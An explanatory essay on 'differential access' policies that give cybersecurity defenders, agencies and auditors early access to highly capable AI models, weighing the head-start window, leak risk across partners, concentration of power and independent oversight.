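In one of its example schemes, a small group of major software companies and security firms would use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later took much the same form. In another, a government or developer would keep a very capable model to itself but use it to test other organisations' defences. A hospital could then learn about its weaknesses without running or protecting the model itself.

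Defenders' head start depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. UK AISI regards the 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up as a short window for defenders to prepare. It doesn't know whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. Attackers could also steal a model sooner. If the window is five months and a defender gets access after two, the defender has three months left to find flaws, test fixes and install them.

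*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) warns that defenders can waste this time. It compares restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which helps only if people use the time to make and distribute vaccines. A hospital with access to a strong model still needs staff who can supervise it and connect it to old systems without interrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the defenders who most need help, pay for tools that fit their work, and send engineers to install them.

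Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that federal agencies seem to have been less involved than large technology companies in the early-access programmes. They propose that the White House negotiate agreements with developers that cover future models as well as current ones, so that agencies keep their access as models improve. In the invented case, such an agreement would remove most of the 30 days it takes to obtain the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also want agencies to use cheaper models where possible, since Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

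The criteria for differential access in *Asymmetry by Design* favour organisations with strong security and a large role in protecting computer systems. A software company or national cybersecurity agency would do well on both, but a small auditor or state regulator might do badly even if its work was essential for checking a developer. Applying differential access to oversight would therefore require a separate category for such bodies, or a central team that could run the model for them.

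The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. For example, if each of 50 partners independently had a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent. With 10 partners, it would be about 10 percent. Ordinary security measures can reduce the risk, but stolen passwords or a list of unfixed flaws could still do a lot of damage.

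Giving fewer organisations access reduces the risk of leaks but concentrates power. At its most extreme, Deny by Default would leave only developers and governments with the strongest models. A government could then use them to attack other countries or watch its own citizens, and independent researchers would lack the means to detect it. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricted access also makes developers' claims about their models harder to verify. Giving independent auditors early access could reduce both problems.

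Differential access gives chosen organisations a model before the public and most attackers have it. These organisations still get it later than the developer's own staff unless both start using it at the same time. A head start on attackers may be enough for defenders, but for a body that has to monitor a developer's internal use of AI, the weeks before anyone outside has access may matter most, especially if the developer is using the model to build its successor.
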